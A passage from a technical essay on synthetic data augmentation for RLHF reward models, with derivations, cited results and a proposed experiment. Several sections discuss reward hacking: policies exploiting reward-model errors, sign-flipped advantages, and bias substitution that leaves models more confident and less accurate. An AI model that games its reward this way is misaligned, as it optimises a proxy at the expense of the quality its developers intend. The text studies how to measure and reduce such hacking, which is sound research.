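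For a linear head, lowering the scores of high-scoring synthetic points is also nearly equivalent to weight decay. In the method of Trabucco and colleagues, a search climbs the gradient of the score, and training then lowers the score of the point it reaches relative to its starting point. A linear head has the same gradient, $w$, everywhere, so $T$ steps of size $\eta$ move every embedding by $\eta T w$. If training treats the end point as fixed, lowering its score with strength $\alpha$ changes the weights exactly as the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\eta T\|w\|^2$ would. The search therefore identifies no specific errors to correct, and a developer could get the same result from weight decay without generating any points.

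These guarantees don't extend to a head with a hidden layer. Tao and colleagues use such a head in LENS, so the derivation doesn't cover their results. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the head is still linear within each of many small regions of embedding space. The inequality holds if all four embeddings of two pairs lie in one region. Otherwise, the score can be nonlinear between them, and the mixed label can have the curvature error that grows with the square of the distance between parents. Mixing near neighbors should therefore be safer than mixing at random, and the difference should be much larger for a head with a hidden layer than for a linear one.

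### Comparisons that nobody made

Using the same weight for both responses is essential when the pairs come from different prompts. Suppose a head scores the two responses to prompt A at 5 and 4 and those to prompt B at 1 and 0, with the preferred response first each time. Both margins are 1. Let the preferred mixture give A the weight $a$ and the rejected mixture give A the weight $b$. The new margin is

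$$\big[5a + (1-a)\big] - 4b = 1 + 4(a-b)$$

With $a = b$, the margin is 1, as in the real pairs. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, it is −2.2, although the label still marks the preferred mixture as the winner. The head's loss on this mixed pair is 2.31, even though it ranks both real pairs correctly. If a developer draws the two weights independently and uniformly, 28% of the mixed pairs have a negative margin.

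Training can reduce these losses by moving the scores for A and B closer together. Lowering both A scores by 4 would make every margin 1 and leave the real losses unchanged. That would be harmless if the head could subtract a separate constant for each prompt, but it has to use weights that all prompts share. If the answers to A score higher because they contain working code, for example, the head may learn to give working code less weight, including on prompts where it separates a good answer from a bad one.

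The synthetic label may also be wrong. A judge might well think the weaker answer to A is better than the stronger answer to B. The printed LENS formula pairs every preferred embedding with every rejected one, so its labels are all correct only if this never happens.

Comparing responses to different prompts isn't a mistake in itself. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for it in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, on the grounds that annotators make fewer errors when two responses differ more in quality, and that responses to different prompts differ more on average. They prove that such comparisons give more accurate labels if, among other conditions, the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak. In their example with normally distributed scores, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the variance of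 the scores raises this to 72.5%. Comparing across prompts would double the variance if quality varied as much between prompts as within them.

But that theory assumes an annotator who looks at both responses and can choose either one, whereas a formula always labels the preferred embedding as the winner. The theory also assumes that a poem and a piece of tax advice have values on a common scale, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt never establish.

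### Where prior shift reappears

SMOTE's best-documented harm to predicted probabilities comes from making a rare class common. Preference pairs have no rare class, because the first response wins half the time when the order is random, and adding synthetic pairs in random order doesn't change that. Swapping the responses also reverses the sign of the predicted log-odds, so overestimates and underestimates cancel and the calibration intercept stays at zero. Any damage should therefore appear in the calibration slope. If a reward model is trained on separate pass-or-fail labels, however, failures can be rare, and oversampling them shifts the prior as in any other classifier.

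Prompt types can be rare too. Suppose 95% of pairs come from ordinary chat, where the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and 5% come from dangerous requests, where a short refusal is usually best and the longer answer wins 20% of the time. If the head has a single weight for length that doesn't vary with the prompt, it learns that longer answers win 67.5% of the time. If a developer oversamples the dangerous requests until they make up half of the data, that figure falls to 45%. The head then scores shorter answers higher even in chat, where judges usually prefer longer ones.

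A more flexible head, or an embedding that represents length differently for the two kinds of prompt, could avoid this compromise. If the developer expects many dangerous requests after release, the new weighting may be right. Otherwise, the developer can scale down the loss on the oversampled type until its total weight is back to 5%.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that when judges disagree with one another, adding a near-copy of one response to the same prompt can lead standard regularized training to learn a substantially different reward, even if the win rates in the data are exactly right. This happens because the training ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, and a copy changes the set of opponents.

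A small example shows how a duplicate can flip the order. Three descriptions of a city emphasize romance, art and food. Romance beats food 70% of the time, art beats romance 60%, and food beats art 55%. If each description counts as winning half the time against itself, romance has an average win rate of 53.3% and art 51.7%. Adding a copy of the romance description gives art another opponent that it usually beats, so art now averages 53.8% and romance 52.5%.

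Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar change in an experiment with descriptions of Paris, where a language model stood in for judges with different tastes. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward before they added near-copies, and descriptions about art had the highest afterwards. Rewards stayed roughly the same under their own method, which weights each response by how much of the response space lies closest to it, so near-copies share a weight between them. The experiment used one prompt and preferences designed to differ sharply, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

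SMOTE produces near-copies when neighbors are close, and copying alone can change the ranking. The duplication arm of an experiment is therefore not a neutral control for SMOTE.

### When the size of the scores matters

Doubling the score gaps, as in the 80% example, doesn't affect best-of-$n$ selection, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving the Kullback-Leibler penalty. If two responses are equally likely at the start and the penalty weight is 1, the optimal policy writes the better one 4 times as often as the other with the correct gap of 1.39, and 16 times as often with a gap of 2.77. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, and that measures based only on ranking can't detect the difference.

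The relative strength of an uncertainty penalty also depends on the scale of the reward scores if the penalty doesn't scale with them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) subtract from each response's score a multiple of its distance from ordinary responses. Doubling the scores halves the relative strength of that penalty. A penalty based on disagreement within a group of reward models would mostly keep its relative strength, because doubling every model's scores also doubles their disagreement.

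Training methods that divide rewards by the group's standard deviation remove the scale. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, doubling all the scores changes nothing, as long as the Kullback-Leibler penalty is added after the division. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so it keeps the scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. Two responses with scores of 1.00 and 1.02 get normalized rewards of −1 and 1, the same as two responses with scores of 0 and 5. On prompts where all the responses are about equally good, a tiny artifact of synthetic training could therefore determine which one the policy learns to write. GRPO should protect against overconfidence caused by mixing, but not against small errors in ranking.

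### Can a policy reach an error off the manifold?

A language model can only write text, so a reward model's error at a vector that no text produces does no harm by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. It proves under practical assumptions that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states, building on the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different texts produce different hidden states, even after training. It leaves open how close a prompt can get to the steered states, which matters because a reward head that is wrong at a synthetic vector will usually be wrong very near it too.

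With a linear head, one can calculate how far the error spreads. A training step of size $\eta$ on a synthetic pair with difference $d_s$ changes the margin of a real pair with difference $d_r$ by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\; d_s^\top d_r$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability for the synthetic pair. If the two differences are at right angles, the real pair's margin doesn't change at all. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, a random direction has a typical cosine of only 1/64 with any given real difference, so a purely random error hardly affects any particular response.

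The effect of synthetic pairs also depends on the number of real pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that comparisons determine only the directions of the weight vector that affect score differences. A thousand real pairs span at most 1,000 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, leaving at least 3,096 undetermined. A linear head trained by gradient descent from zero gets no weight in those directions from real pairs or from same-weight mixtures, whose differences are combinations of the real ones. Noise, a learned generator and separate mixing weights across prompts can add weight there.

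These calculations support the view that off-manifold errors are mostly harmless, at least for a linear head and mild selection. But optimization selects the highest-scoring responses rather than random ones. Suppose synthetic training has left an unwanted component $e$ in the weight vector. If the features are independent and each has variance 1, the resulting score error has a standard deviation of $\|e\|$ across responses. If responses were selected only for this error, the top one would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average among 16 candidates, and about 4.9 among a million.

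An error in the reward model need not make the policy worse. If the error is unrelated to quality, it acts like independent noise, which slows improvement without reversing it. Gold reward falls only if responses get worse as they trigger the error more strongly. That seems more likely late in training, once the policy produces text unlike anything in the preference data.

Miao and colleagues found direct signs of this move away from the data. Their reward model compresses each response to a short code that keeps only information about preferences. They fitted a normal distribution to the codes of responses from before reinforcement learning and measured how far later responses lay from it, adjusting for how much the codes vary in each direction. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking were consistently much farther away than the others.

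However, the pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer who checks distances in their embeddings may find nothing unusual about a hacked response. That weakens the case for using distance from real embeddings as the only safeguard for either synthetic points or the policy's own responses.

The two views mainly disagree about the duration of optimization. For best-of-16 selection, the argument that off-manifold errors do little harm seems stronger. We have no good reason to rely on that argument for thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The argument also fails when the optimizer can change latents directly, as Su and colleagues' video generator could.

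### Errors that reverse an update

Another question is how much the reward head can change before the training signal fails. In Dr. GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often results from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad responses more likely.

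For a linear head, the smallest change in $w$ that can flip the sign of response $j$'s advantage has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ the embedding and $\bar h$ the group's average embedding. An advantage of 0.3 has a radius of 0.15 if the embedding is 2 away from the average, but only 0.03 if it is 10 away. An unusual response needs a larger advantage before its sign is equally trustworthy.

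Ono and colleagues multiplied each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which shrinks uncertain updates and reverses the most uncertain ones. They compared the resulting policies with human-written reference responses, using a Skywork reward model as the gold judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
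| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Best of three other remedies | 47.0 | 78.3 | 38.3 |
| Weighting by $\Delta_j$ | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The weighting made a large difference in two of these settings and none in the third. Ono and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold judge couldn't do. When the Kullback-Leibler penalty was very weak, gold reward collapsed with or without the weighting.

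Their measurements during training are more relevant to synthetic features. On summaries written by the policy itself, the reward model's accuracy fell toward 50% as ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point, and the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew. With the weighting, accuracy stayed around 60%. No synthetic points were involved, so reward models lose accuracy under optimization even without augmentation. Training on synthetic features could slow or speed up that loss.

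Developers can also use the radius in a test that takes little compute and no reinforcement learning. They can train one linear head with synthetic pairs and one without, rescale the first to match the second as closely as possible, and measure the length of the remaining difference. Any response whose radius is larger than that length will certainly keep its sign. The rescaling is necessary because doubling all the weights changes them a lot but flips no signs. The test is conservative, since a difference in weights seldom points in the worst direction for a given response. Ono and colleagues found that the radius also predicted which signs would survive changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, so the test may be informative for reward models with a trainable backbone.

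### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer might use synthetic pairs to remove a known bias, for example by oversampling pairs in which the shorter answer won. Lamparth and colleagues show why reducing the targeted bias wouldn't be enough. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, with four runs for each.

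Average length fell from 204 tokens with no length penalty to 170 with the strongest one, as intended. Over the same range, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

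Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that optimization pressure moves from length to another feature that the reward model also overvalues. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, so some of the loss may come from cutting useful text, which would be overcorrection rather than substitution. The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

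They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Their proof constructs four starting policies that are identical on every such score but have different outcomes after optimization. A test that distinguishes these outcomes has to include responses from the optimized policies and measure features other than the one the developer set out to correct. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included enough information to rule out substitution.

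Synthetic features are less precise than a length penalty because an interpolated pair changes the weight on every feature in which its parents differ. Pressure could therefore move to several features at once, including some that nobody has named. Pushing down rewards across whole regions carries a different risk, since excessive pessimism can evidently do more harm than good. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) tested a standard method that prepares for the worst plausible reward. That method reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO. The paper's own method, which compares each policy with the best alternative under the same plausible reward, reached 1.43. None of these runs used an explicit Kullback-Leibler penalty.

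### An experiment that could refute the predictions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream behavior, rather than by its raw scores. An experiment on synthetic features would need all three measures. It could follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton and train small proxy reward models on labels from a large gold reward model.

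All proxies would share a frozen backbone and the same real pairs, in one set of 1,000 and another of 50,000. Each method would be used to train both a linear head and a head with one hidden layer. Every augmented arm would add the same number of synthetic pairs with the same total weight and keep the original balance of prompt types. A second version of duplication and SMOTE would let the rare types gain weight, to separate the effect of the added points from the effect of changing that balance. Weight decay and temperature scaling would serve as low-compute baselines. All tuning would use held-out preferences, never gold reward.

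Four measurements would follow.

1. Calibration slope and Brier score on held-out pairs, before and after temperature scaling.
2. Selection error, on responses from the starting policy and again on responses from each optimized policy.
3. Signed gap. Proxy and gold scores have different zero points and units, so for each prompt the researchers would subtract the starting policy's average from both and divide by the standard deviation of its scores. The gap is the standardized proxy score minus the standardized gold score.
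4. Gold reward at matched distances from the starting policy, for best-of-$n$ selection, GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

To guard against biases that the proxy and the first gold model share, the researchers would add a second gold judge from another model family and have humans judge a sample. They would also track length, stated confidence and flattery.

| Arm | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
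| No augmentation | with 1,000 pairs, overconfident; gold reward rises and then falls | no fall even in the longest runs |
| Duplication of rare prompt types | little change if the balance of types stays the same; worse on common types if rare ones gain weight | equal harm in both versions |
| SMOTE within rare prompt types | ranking close to duplication with a linear head; lower calibration slope | slope equal to or above duplication's |
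| Mixup, same weight for both responses, preferred always first | with a linear head, nearly the same ranking but a lower slope; more ranking errors with a hidden layer | slope no lower than without augmentation |
| Mixup, half of the pairs swapped | higher slope than with the preferred response first; no advantage over temperature scaling | a clear advantage after temperature scaling |
| Mixup, separate weights across prompts | higher selection error within prompts than with equal weights | selection error no higher |
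| Learned generator, as in LENS | lower selection error with 1,000 pairs, but no better calibration; the lead shrinks in long optimization | a lead that holds or grows at every distance |
| Pushed-down points | with a linear head, the same as weight decay; with a hidden layer, a smaller signed gap and a later fall, perhaps from a lower peak | a linear head that differs from weight decay, or a signed gap that is no smaller |

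The predictions for linear heads are the firmest, because they follow from algebra and depend on few assumptions about the data. The prediction about the learned generator is closer to a guess, because it assumes that the LENS gains come from regularization and that the gold scores used to measure them miss errors that longer optimization would reveal.

For linear heads, the researchers could also trace how much of a growing signed gap the synthetic points caused. Let $w_{\text{aug}}$ and $w_{\text{real}}$ be the weights with and without augmentation, on a common scale, and let $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_t$ be the average embeddings of the policy's responses at the start and at step $t$. The part of the rise in proxy score that comes from augmentation is exactly

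$$(w_{\text{aug}} - w_{\text{real}})^\top(\bar h_t - \bar h_0)$$

If gold reward falls while this quantity stays near zero, the policy is exploiting errors that were already in the real data. If the quantity grows instead, the policy is exploiting errors that the reward model learned from the synthetic labels.
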